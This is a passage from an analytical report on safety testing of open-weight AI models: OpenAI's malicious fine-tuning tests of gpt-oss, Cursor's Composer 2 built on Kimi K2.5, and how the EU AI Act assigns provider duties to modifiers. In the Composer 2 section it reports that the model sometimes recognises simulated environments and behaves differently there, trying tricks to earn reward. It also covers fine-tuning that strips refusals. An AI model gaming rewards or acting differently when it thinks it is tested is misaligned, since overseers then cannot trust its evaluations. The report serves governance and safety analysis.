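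The limit on tools will probably stop holding even if nobody retrains the model. OpenAI tried some more elaborate set-ups for hacking, none of which improved results by more than four percentage points, but it did not test teams of agents that divide up a task. Many of the failures it saw were in planning and time management, which better software around the model might partly correct.

### Comparisons that go out of date

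SecureBio used DeepSeek R1-0528 for comparison because it was then the strongest open-weight model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before OpenAI had finished testing, so OpenAI included them in the comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

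By November 2026, Reflection was comparing Beam with 12 other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. On a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 scored at least 48.3%, well above the median expert's score. Attackers now have many capable open-weight models to choose from, so gpt-oss itself adds less danger than it did in 2025. But a customer's model could still be harmful, and these results don't show how it compares with today's alternatives.

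OpenAI also warns against judging each release only by what it adds, because a series of seemingly small steps could together reach a dangerous level. It says developers should consider the absolute risk as well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make the same point and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. The same problem could arise in a chain of customers if each one trained the previous customer's model and compared its own only with that model.

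### What outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them. It added training data on finding errors in protocols, a new test with unpublished protocols and separate figures for refusals. It declined to use stronger agent software in all the evaluations because it expected little further gain.

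METR (2025) reports that it made 17 of the recommendations and considered six urgent. In METR's view, OpenAI fully carried out five of those six and partly addressed the other, a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first replied that it judges High capability through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

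Without knowing the threshold, a customer cannot tell how far below it the fine-tuned model scored. If the gap is large, moderate extra training is probably safe, but if it is small, even a slight gain could push the model over the threshold. Some proposals, covered in a later section, would require developers to leave a safety margin for later modification.

As an example of what it was not asked to assess, METR describes a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights for others to develop further. METR says this would be outside OpenAI's threat model, even if the start-up raised the model's dangerous capabilities by accident. Tse and colleagues describe how the harm could then spread. Once a well-resourced group publishes a modified model, ordinary users can run it without the skill needed to make it. So an assumption about attackers' skill may hold only until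 someone more skilled publishes a modified model.

METR's review also had limits. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account for approval. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to an earlier draft of the study, but says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

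### Few developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They add that most research covers fine-tuning, although merging models, compressing them or editing their weights can also make them less safe. No standard procedure covers all of these.

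Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains why the company did not test malicious fine-tuning on its 32-billion-parameter coding model. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It compared the model with three other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, and found that it generally performed at or below their level on dangerous tasks. Meta said it intended to explore malicious fine-tuning in future. Its assumption may hold for many criminals, but not for a company with its own machine-learning team, which could make the model more dangerous without meaning to.

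Meta took a similar approach with Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from August 2026 that runs on consumer hardware. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, gives benchmark results in biology and chemistry but none for a maliciously fine-tuned version. Meta inferred the model's cybersecurity risk from that of Muse Spark 1.0 instead of measuring it directly. Muse Spark's risk had been rated moderate or lower, and Muse Glimmer is generally weaker. That inference is reasonable for the model as released, but a customer could make Muse Glimmer better than Muse Spark at hacking by training it intensively for that purpose.

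Reflection's biology comparison likewise used the released version of Beam, with its refusals in place. Amazon's published capability evaluations cover a finished Nova model, and OpenAI's started from a near-final checkpoint. None of these results shows what a customer could achieve by starting from an early checkpoint.

Tse and colleagues say worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning are necessary for open-weight releases. They also want developers to repeat the tests after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, tools or form of release.

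A company that sells early checkpoints as a service is well placed to follow this advice. Amazon could continue pre-training each Nova checkpoint on a large biology archive, build a helpful-only version of the result, and publish its scores with the amounts of data and compute used. Because Forge customers train on Amazon's computers, Amazon could measure how much data and compute each customer uses and ask for a new test when one exceeds the tested amounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what its customers do, so customers would have to compare their own training with the tested amounts. Customers using gpt-oss would have little information for this comparison, because OpenAI lists the sources of its biology data but not the total amount, and gives the attacker's budget only as seven figures.

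## Cursor's Composer 2: a product trained on another company's model

Comparing a customer's training with what the original developer tested requires knowing which model the customer started from. Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI tool for programmers, launched its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. The public learned that it was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, because a user intercepted Cursor's network traffic.

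### From launch to confirmation

Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) reported the launch as Cursor's attempt to keep pace with larger AI companies. In its announcement, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor gave prices and benchmark scores and credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". A careful reader could infer from this that Cursor had started with an existing model. Even a later version of the post, which links to a technical report, does not name Kimi.

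Cursor had been just as reticent about Composer 1 in October 2025. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026) reports that when Cursor's head of research, Sasha Rush, was asked whether that model was a fine-tuned open-source one, he answered that the company was focused on reinforcement learning.

A developer who posts on X as Fynn found out about Composer 2 within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a local proxy server and read the outgoing requests, which contained this model identifier, as VentureBeat reports:

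```
accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast
```

Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, and "rl" is reinforcement learning. The numbers look like a date and a training step. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in Composer 1.5 and soon did the same in Composer 2. The discovery therefore depended on what Fynn called "probably an oversight".

On 20 March Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president for developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base". The same day, Moonshot identified the base as Kimi K2.5 in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. It congratulated Cursor and said the company had used the model through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting firm, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". According to Dataconomy (2026), Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to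 do better with the next model.

Some Moonshot employees had earlier posted that Cursor had no authorisation, then deleted the posts. Moonshot's official statement is better evidence than those posts, although the agreement itself is private.

### A quarter of what?

Robinson also wrote that about a quarter of "the compute spent on the final model" went into the base and the rest into Cursor's training. Sanger (2026) quoted the post in full. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) repeats the figure correctly, but The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) misreports it as a quarter of the pre-training.

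The second version would leave out reinforcement learning and imply that Cursor did three times as much pre-training as Moonshot. Moonshot trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens, on top of an earlier model's pre-training. Three times that would be at least 45 trillion tokens, nearly twice what Reflection used to pre-train Beam from scratch. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, makes a much smaller claim in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, where he describes Cursor's continued pre-training as "almost sort of pre-training scale". Robinson's original wording, about total compute, is the one to use.

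Even that wording leaves some uncertainty, because Cursor has not published how its three quarters divide between continued pre-training and reinforcement learning. Robinson also did not say whether the figure includes the computing needed to generate answers during reinforcement learning. Cassano estimates that an efficient set-up uses about one unit of computing to generate answers for every three it uses to learn from them. In the extreme case where Cursor's whole share was reinforcement learning, Kimi's 25% would fall to 20% if the figure excludes generation and we add it, or rise to about 31% if the figure includes generation and we remove it.

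Cursor did most of the computing by any of these counts. The next section addresses whether that makes it a provider under the EU AI Act.

### Which Kimi checkpoint?

Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its "base model", but it seems to use the term loosely, for whatever model it started from. In the usual technical sense, the term would make Composer 2 another product built on a pre-alignment checkpoint, like some Nova Forge models.

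The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the starting model and mentions no earlier checkpoint. Its table of "base models" also includes GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, which are finished commercial products. Cursor also ran Kimi K2.5 as a coding agent, and it scored 36.0 on the company's own benchmark. A model that had only been pre-trained would struggle to use a coding agent's tools at all.

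Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), distinguishes K2.5 from Kimi-K2-Base, the pre-trained model underneath it. K2.5 has instant and thinking modes, and can hold conversations or work as an agent. On its product page, *Composer*, Cursor describes its starting point as an "open-source checkpoint". These descriptions suggest that Cursor started from the finished K2.5 that anyone could download. Moonshot could have given Cursor an unreleased version, but neither company has mentioned one.

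Composer 2 was therefore probably built on Moonshot's finished model, so a safety test of Kimi K2.5 would be relevant to it. It is unclear how much of any safety tuning survived the unusually large amount of further training.

### How Cursor trained it

Cursor considered three open-weight models: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It compared how well they knew programming libraries, kept track of a file through many edits, and predicted the code in Cursor's private codebase. Kimi scored 83.2% on the knowledge test, ahead of GLM-5 at 79.2% and DeepSeek at 68.9%. DeepSeek did better on the other two tests, but Cursor chose Kimi for its overall performance and its efficiency on the company's systems. The criteria Cursor describes do not include safety.

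Continued pre-training had three phases. Cursor used most of the compute to train on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, then trained for a shorter time on sequences of up to 256,000 so that the model could handle large codebases. The third phase was a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. According to The Decoder, Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained the model only on code, but the technical report describes the data as mostly code, and Cassano says it included web text.

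To check that this stage was worth the expense, Cursor used the same method on a smaller Qwen model with three different amounts of training. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards in later reinforcement learning.

Cursor ran reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own product, where the model could read and edit files, run commands and search the web. The model attempted each task several times, and the training adjusted all of its weights to favour the better attempts. Cursor rewarded correct, concise code and added smaller rewards for style and communication. It also penalised habits that would annoy a programmer, such as making a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

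Fireworks ran the model during these attempts. After every training step, Cursor sent Fireworks the changes to the weights, so Fireworks took part in the training as well as hosting the original Kimi.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's benchmark, up from Kimi's 36.0. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. The gain on a multilingual test of fixing software was smaller, from 65.1 to 73.7, though Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi on that test.

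### Behaviour tests without a safety evaluation

The technical report does not include a safety evaluation of Composer 2. The word "safety" appears only in a note that OpenAI's filters refused five Terminal-Bench tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, which Cursor scored as zero. This scoring is reasonable for a test of coding ability, but a company that used such scores to choose between versions of a model would count even justified refusals as failures.

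Cursor tested whether the model follows instructions, copes with interruptions, and leaves files alone when a user only asks a question. These tests are useful for safety because a coding agent that edits files without permission can do real damage. They do not show whether the model would write malware on request or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

Cassano also says in the Sequoia Capital interview that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment, and that it then behaves differently, trying tricks that might earn a better reward. Cursor responds by making the simulations as realistic as possible. It also controls the training environments' internet access to limit any effect on outside systems. But if the model can still recognise some simulations, a safety test run in one of them may not predict how it behaves on a customer's computer.

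Qi and colleagues' results give some reason for concern about refusals, since Cursor's training was much larger than theirs. But Cursor's data and methods were also very different, so we can't infer from those results how much of Kimi's safety tuning was left.

Composer 2's specialisation does not provide much assurance either. Sanger said it "won't be able to write poems", and Cassano describes devoting the model's limited capacity to software engineering. But Cursor started from a general-purpose model with a trillion parameters, and OpenAI had found that Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same family, was competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Composer 2 may have lost some biology knowledge during Cursor's training, but only a test would show how much.

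### What a buyer could have read

A company deciding whether to use Composer 2 could look for information from Cursor, Moonshot and Fireworks, if it knew that Moonshot and Fireworks were involved.

Moonshot's licence is a modified version of the MIT licence, which is short, permissive and common in open-source software. A customer quoted the added clause in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, and asked Cursor to confirm or deny that it had used Kimi. A product based on K2.5 must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5'" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. The clause also applies to derivative works.

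*The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* puts Cursor's annual revenue at around $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the threshold. It also reports finding no mention of Kimi in the interface. Robinson said Cursor was following the licence. The Decoder reports that the commercial licence runs through Fireworks. A separate agreement could have replaced the public terms, so *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* does not call the omission a violation. It also raises the question of whether Fireworks was only the host or passed on Moonshot's permission, and whether such a heavily retrained model still counts as a derivative work.

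The clause has obvious gaps as a way of telling buyers where a model came from. Smaller companies can ignore it, and a displayed name does not identify the checkpoint or describe the later training. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces the clause to the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 and notes that Moonshot changed the terms for Kimi K3 a year later.

Fireworks also supplies Kimi K2.5 through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's listing, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), warns that Microsoft shares data with Fireworks and leaves customers to decide whether this is appropriate. Those terms apply to Microsoft's customers who use Kimi directly, so a Cursor user would not learn from them how Fireworks handles Composer 2.

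| Document | Developer named | Relevance to Composer 2's safety |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5*, the model card | Moonshot | Describes the model before Cursor's training |
| Kimi K2.5 licence | Moonshot | No warranty; the added clause covers only attribution |
| Microsoft's listing | Fireworks, as supplier of the hosted version | Data handling for Microsoft's own customers |
| Cursor's launch post | Cursor | None; benchmarks and prices only |
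| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Cursor, with Kimi K2.5 as the base | Training methods and some behaviour tests, but no safety evaluation |

On launch day, a buyer had no reason to open the first three. Suppose a bank wanted to know whether Composer 2 would refuse to write malware. If the bank knew that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, it could look up safety tests of K2.5, ask Cursor what it had done to preserve the refusals, and run the same tests on both models. If it didn't know, it could still test Composer 2 itself, but it could not trace any assurance back to the original developer or find out that one no longer held.

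Customers who know the starting model can also use later findings about it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint evaluation, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A company using a product built on Kimi K3 would want to read it, but would first need to know that the product was based on K3.

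Cursor filled this gap fairly quickly. In *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush), the company names Kimi K2.5 in the opening paragraph and thanks the team behind it. Buyers can now tell which underlying model to examine, but the missing safety evaluation still has to be done.

### Composer 2.5 and the sale to SpaceX

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, according to Digital Applied's *Composer 2.5* (2026), and this time credited Kimi at launch. It also published a more detailed breakdown of the compute, which besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* gives as 85% for Cursor's own training and 7.5% each for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. If Robinson's earlier figure counted the same things, Cursor's training compute had grown from three times Moonshot's to 5.7 times.

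Cursor seems to have built Composer 2.5 from Kimi's open weights rather than from Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Cursor going back to those weights and repeating the recipe it used for Composer 2, with additional training data that Cursor has not disclosed. In that case, Composer 2.5 would have needed its own safety test even if Composer 2 had passed one.

A version number can also cover many slightly different models. Cursor uses real users' reactions as a reward signal and, according to its product page, releases improved checkpoints several times a day. Each update is probably small, but the changes could add up, and a safety test result applies only to the checkpoint tested. If users tend to react badly to refusals, this training might gradually make the model less likely to refuse. Cursor could guard against that by rerunning a fixed set of harmful requests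 before each release, but its product page mentions no such check.

SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and a banner on the same page announces that Cursor is now Grok Build. A Grok Build customer who chooses Composer 2.5 uses a model that Cursor trained from Moonshot's, under a third company's brand. Cursor and SpaceXAI say they are training a much larger successor from scratch, with ten times the total compute. That model would not inherit Kimi's weights or any safety tuning in them, so its developers would have to do all the safety tuning and testing themselves.

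## The EU AI Act's rule for general-purpose models: one third of the training compute

Under the EU AI Act, a company that trains a model from scratch and sells it in the EU is clearly responsible for it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the company started from another developer's weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 and every Nova Forge customer does with Nova. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and its main test for these cases compares how much computing each company did.

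### What a model's provider has to do

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge.

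Article 53 of the Act gives every provider four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Providers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless the model has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add other models to the category.

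Article 55 sets further duties for providers of systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's summary, a provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its equipment from theft and intrusion.

Of the two articles, only Article 55 requires safety evaluations. Article 53 requires a provider to document its tests but does not require it to test for refusals or dangerous knowledge. A customer that becomes a provider could therefore meet its Article 53 duties without checking whether its model refuses harmful requests. The training summary is the only document that either article requires a provider to publish, so a buyer might see no test results even if they exist.

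### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act's articles set no test for when a company that changes someone else's model becomes a provider. Two recitals, explanatory passages before the articles, partly address this. Recital 97 says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 says that a provider's duties after a modification "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". Its example is adding details of the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation.

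Hacker and Holweg write in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that recital 109 could be read as covering only changes by the original provider. They reject that reading, partly because the original provider often knows nothing about what others do with its model. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech, and nobody would have to assess the resulting model if modifiers could never become providers.

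The Commission also decided that modifiers can become providers, but only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Its indicative sign of such a change is

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

Sometimes the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a fixed value:

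- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of 10²⁵, if the original model has systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of 10²³, if it does not

A modifier that becomes a provider has the following duties.

| Modifier's position | Article 53 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Not above the line | None as a model provider | None |
| Above the line, no systemic risk | All four duties, for the modification and its data only | None |
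| Above the line, original model has systemic risk | The same | All duties, and the modifier must notify the Commission |

The Commission applies recital 109's limit to the documentation, the copyright policy and the data summary, but mentions no such limit for Article 55. This makes sense, because nobody can test a round of training separately from the model it produced. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original provider keeps its duties for the original model, so both companies may have to comply.

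A different rule applies to later training by the original provider. The Commission considers everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run to be the same model, regardless of how long the later training lasts or what the new version is called. The provider has to update its documentation and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks. If Amazon trained an early Nova checkpoint on chemistry papers, the result would still be the same model, but a customer who did so with enough compute would become the provider of a new model.

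The European Commission says it could not find a good boundary between one model and the next because developers constantly make small changes and often sell retrained versions under new names. Models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As a side effect, a version released today can share that extension if it comes from the same pre-training run as one of those models. A modifier that becomes the provider of a new model today would presumably not get the extra time.

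### A Forge customer at 2%

A Nova Forge customer who continues training a pre-trained checkpoint with 2% of the compute that Amazon used for Nova would need about 17 times as much to reach the one-third threshold. For a model like Beam, 2% corresponds to 476 billion tokens, already an enormous archive for one company, and one third corresponds to about 7.9 trillion.

The customer's model may never have had safety tuning, but the compute test doesn't measure that. The result would be the same for a customer that spent the same 2% on Amazon's finished, safety-tuned Nova. Neither customer is likely to become a provider, so neither would have duties under Article 53 or 55.

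The answer could change if the customer does not know how much compute the original developer used. Two per cent of Beam's pre-training compute is 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is far below 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the actual total, but twice the fixed value for models without systemic risk. If the developer kept its figure secret and the customer could not estimate it, the fixed value would apply and the same training would exceed it. A Forge customer planning a large run should therefore ask Amazon for Nova's training compute, or at least for the value of one third of it.

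It is also uncertain whether the customer would legally count as the modifier. In a footnote, the Commission says this depends on the case, and that control of the weights may be an important factor. Forge customers never receive the weights, so Amazon could count as the modifier. On the other hand, AWS tells customers that the models are theirs, and the customer chooses the data and the purpose and has exclusive use of the result under the contract. If Amazon is the modifier, the customer's model would be a later version of Amazon's own, and Amazon's duties would cover it however much compute the modification used.

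The Act treats a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk AI system as that system's provider. Hacker and Holweg would extend this rule to general-purpose models. A Forge customer that named its model after itself would then become a provider regardless of compute, but an invented name would not trigger the rule. The Commission's guidelines contain no such rule for models already on the market.

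Amazon may still have some responsibility for customers' modifications that fall below the threshold. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large modifications would change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of many smaller modifications. If Nova has systemic risk, Amazon's assessment should arguably cover what a customer could make of an early checkpoint with modest training. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss show one way to do this.

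### Composer 2 at nine times the threshold

Cursor's position is very different. If Kimi supplied a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, as Cursor's Lee Robinson said, Cursor's modification was three times the size of the original, and nine times the threshold:

¾ ÷ ¼ = 3, and 3 ÷ ⅓ = 9

For most models, the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. Cursor's share would be about 7 to 12 times the threshold whether or not Robinson's figure included the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning.

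Kimi K2.5's published size allows a rough estimate of its total training compute. The model has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens on top of the 15.5 trillion it had used for Kimi K2. The Commission gives its formula only for models that use every parameter for every token, so the estimate below, like the one for Beam, counts active parameters. All compute figures are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

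| Estimate | K2.5's own training only | Including Kimi K2's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's compute | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| One third of that | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Cursor's compute, at three times Moonshot's | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| Composer 2 in total | 11.5 | 23.4 |

The second column is probably more accurate. Cursor's published breakdown for Composer 2.5 lists equal shares for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, which fits their nearly equal token counts. Both columns leave out Moonshot's reinforcement learning, so their figures may be somewhat low.

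Both totals exceed 10²⁵ FLOP (10 × 10²⁴), the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The lower total exceeds it by only 15%, which is within the 30% error that the Commission accepts. Moonshot's own compute is below 10²⁵ in both columns. The Commission tells companies that start from existing weights to include the compute that went into those weights, so a modified model can exceed 10²⁵ even if the original did not. On these estimates, Composer 2 may be an example.

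The same method gives about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Composer 2.5. Cursor's 85% share of that would be 17 times the one-third threshold.

These estimates come from public remarks and rounded numbers and do not settle the legal status of Cursor or its models. The guidelines are not binding, the Commission assesses each case separately, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider can also try to show that its model is not among the most advanced, despite the compute used to train it.

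Cursor might argue that a coding model is too specialised to count as general-purpose, but the Commission's final guidelines weaken that argument, especially for a model built on a general-purpose one. In a preliminary document from 2025, the Commission gave models that can only write code as an example of narrow models. Hacker and Holweg objected that a model that writes software can affect many fields, because software runs everything from hospitals to financial markets. In the final guidelines, the Commission counts code as text and no longer lists coding among its examples of narrow tasks.

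If Composer 2 has systemic risk and Cursor is its provider, Article 55 requires Cursor to conduct a safety evaluation. Cursor's technical report does not include one, but Cursor could have given one to the AI Office without publishing it.

### Open questions about early checkpoints

The Commission seems to have written its rule with finished models in mind. If a customer starts from a checkpoint, "the original model" could mean the checkpoint or the finished model that the developer later made from it. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam took about 1.7 times as much processor time as its pre-training. If all of that time counted, and processor utilization was the same throughout, a third of the finished model's compute would equal 90% of the pre-training compute. A customer that used half as much compute as the pre-training run would then exceed the one-third threshold only if the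 original model is the pre-trained checkpoint rather than the finished Beam.

The guidelines support basing the threshold on either the developer's full training compute or only the compute used to reach the checkpoint. The Commission says that different stages of a model's development are not different models, which favours the full compute. But the test is meant to measure how much the customer changed the model they started from, which was the checkpoint. Using the checkpoint's compute would also lower the threshold for customers who start from earlier checkpoints, whose models are the most likely to lack the developer's safety tuning.

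The same uncertainty affects what counts as a significant change. A customer's model may be no less safe than the early checkpoint, because neither was trained to refuse harmful requests, but it could be much more likely than the finished model to help with them, even though the customer removed no safeguards. The Commission does not say which comparison to make when the results differ.

Selling an early checkpoint to a single EU customer would probably count as placing it on the market, even if the developer never released it to the public. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes internal development versions, but the Commission considers a model to be on the market once a developer first makes it available to another company in the EU, including through a cloud service. Because Forge customers can get new Nova models early, Amazon's duties for a new model could begin before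 its public launch.

If the finished Nova is already on the EU market, the checkpoint is arguably part of the same model, and Amazon's documentation should cover it. Customers could then ask Amazon for information about the version they are using.

A developer outside the EU can also clearly and unequivocally rule out use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission considers that company the model's provider, however much it trained the model. A customer that used only 2% of the original training compute would therefore have all of a provider's duties.

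The Commission does not explain whether successive modifications add up. Suppose a customer trains its model four times, using 10% of the original compute each time. The total is 40%, which exceeds the one-third threshold, but each round is well below it. Adding the rounds together would be consistent with how the Commission treats an original provider's later training, and would stop companies from avoiding the rule by splitting up their training.

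A chain of companies is harder to deal with. If each of three companies adds 30% to the compute of the model it received, the total grows to

1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times the original

The last model has used more than twice the training compute of the original, but none of the three companies added more than a third of the compute used to train the model it started with. If the combined total passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the last model would be presumed under the Act to pose systemic risk, but it would be unclear which company was responsible for addressing that risk.

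### Why use compute at all?

Companies can work out before training begins whether they will cross a compute threshold. Judging whether capabilities or risks have changed significantly would instead require expensive tests, and people could disagree about the results.

Using a share of the original compute also treats models of different sizes equally. Training a large model on a given archive takes more compute than training a small one, so customers of large models would reach a fixed limit with less data. The Commission adds that a modification of this size usually involves a lot of new data, which the copyright and data-summary duties concern.

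The threshold benefits small firms most. Hardly any of them could afford a third of the compute used to train a large model, so they can adapt one without becoming its provider. The European Commission says in its online answers that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and presents the high threshold as a way to let companies build on existing models without excessive regulation. It conceded in the guidelines that few modifications would meet the criterion at the time. Composer 2 suggests that this was already changing less than a year later.

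The test can miss large changes in a model's safety because they can take very little compute. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and safety tuning itself is a small part of training. A customer can therefore skip or undo safety tuning and stay far below the one-third threshold. Conversely, a company that adds 40% more ordinary web text might change its model's risks very little and still become a provider.

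Distillation is another way to gain ability with little compute. A customer that trains its model to imitate a stronger one does not have to count the compute that went into the stronger model. The customer's model could therefore become much more capable than a regulator would expect from the compute counted.

In principle, the Commission could still act against a small but dangerous modification, because the legal test is whether the change is significant, and compute is only an indication of that. A company that trained a systemic-risk model to stop refusing requests might become its provider after a few hours of training. But the Commission's online answers describe the exceptional cases as "specifically" those above one third, so a company that relied on them would have reason to feel misled if the Commission acted against a smaller modification. The Commission also ignores safeguards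 when it decides whether a model has systemic risk, which makes it harder to argue that removing them changes the model's legal category.

Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check of whether the modification introduces new risks or worsens existing ones. This would catch their hate-speech model, but a small firm would have to think through the possible harms before it knew whether the rules applied. For early checkpoints, a simpler addition might achieve much of the same effect by testing whether the customer started from a version that had already received its safety tuning. The seller knows this, so the customer could find out without any effort.

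### Relying on an earlier model's evaluation

Providers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drew up in 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers. The chapter on safety and security is only for providers of systemic-risk models, and it allows them to do less for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

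The older model must qualify as a "safe reference model". In general, this means it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, its provider judged the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report. A model on the market before the Code came out can also qualify. The company relying on the older model must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

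The provider then compares the new model with the older one, separately for each risk. The new model must not create a materially different way for harm to occur or score noticeably higher on quick, up-to-date tests of relevant abilities. It must also have no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. If the model meets these conditions, the provider does not need to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk, but it must still run the comparison tests itself.

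A model built from an early checkpoint would usually fail a safety comparison if the reference is the developer's finished model, because missing refusals are a known difference in safeguards. The customer could try to compensate with its own safety tuning and filters, but it would have to show that they work about as well as the developer's.

The outcome could be better for risks the developer judged acceptable because the model lacked the ability to cause harm. Nova 2 Lite is an example of the difference, assuming the Code applied to it. METR's conclusion about automated AI research concerned what the model could do, so missing refusals would not matter much. Amazon's conclusion about weapons relied partly on its safety systems, which the customer's model might not have. A customer could therefore qualify for the automated research risk but not for the weapons risk.

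Refusals can hide what a finished model knows, so a fair comparison would use the developer's results from testing without safeguards, which a Forge customer would have to get from Amazon. But a customer below the one-third threshold has no duties under Article 55, so it has no legal reason to make the comparison.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

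The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies. It is therefore unknown whether any of them became a provider by modifying someone else's model.

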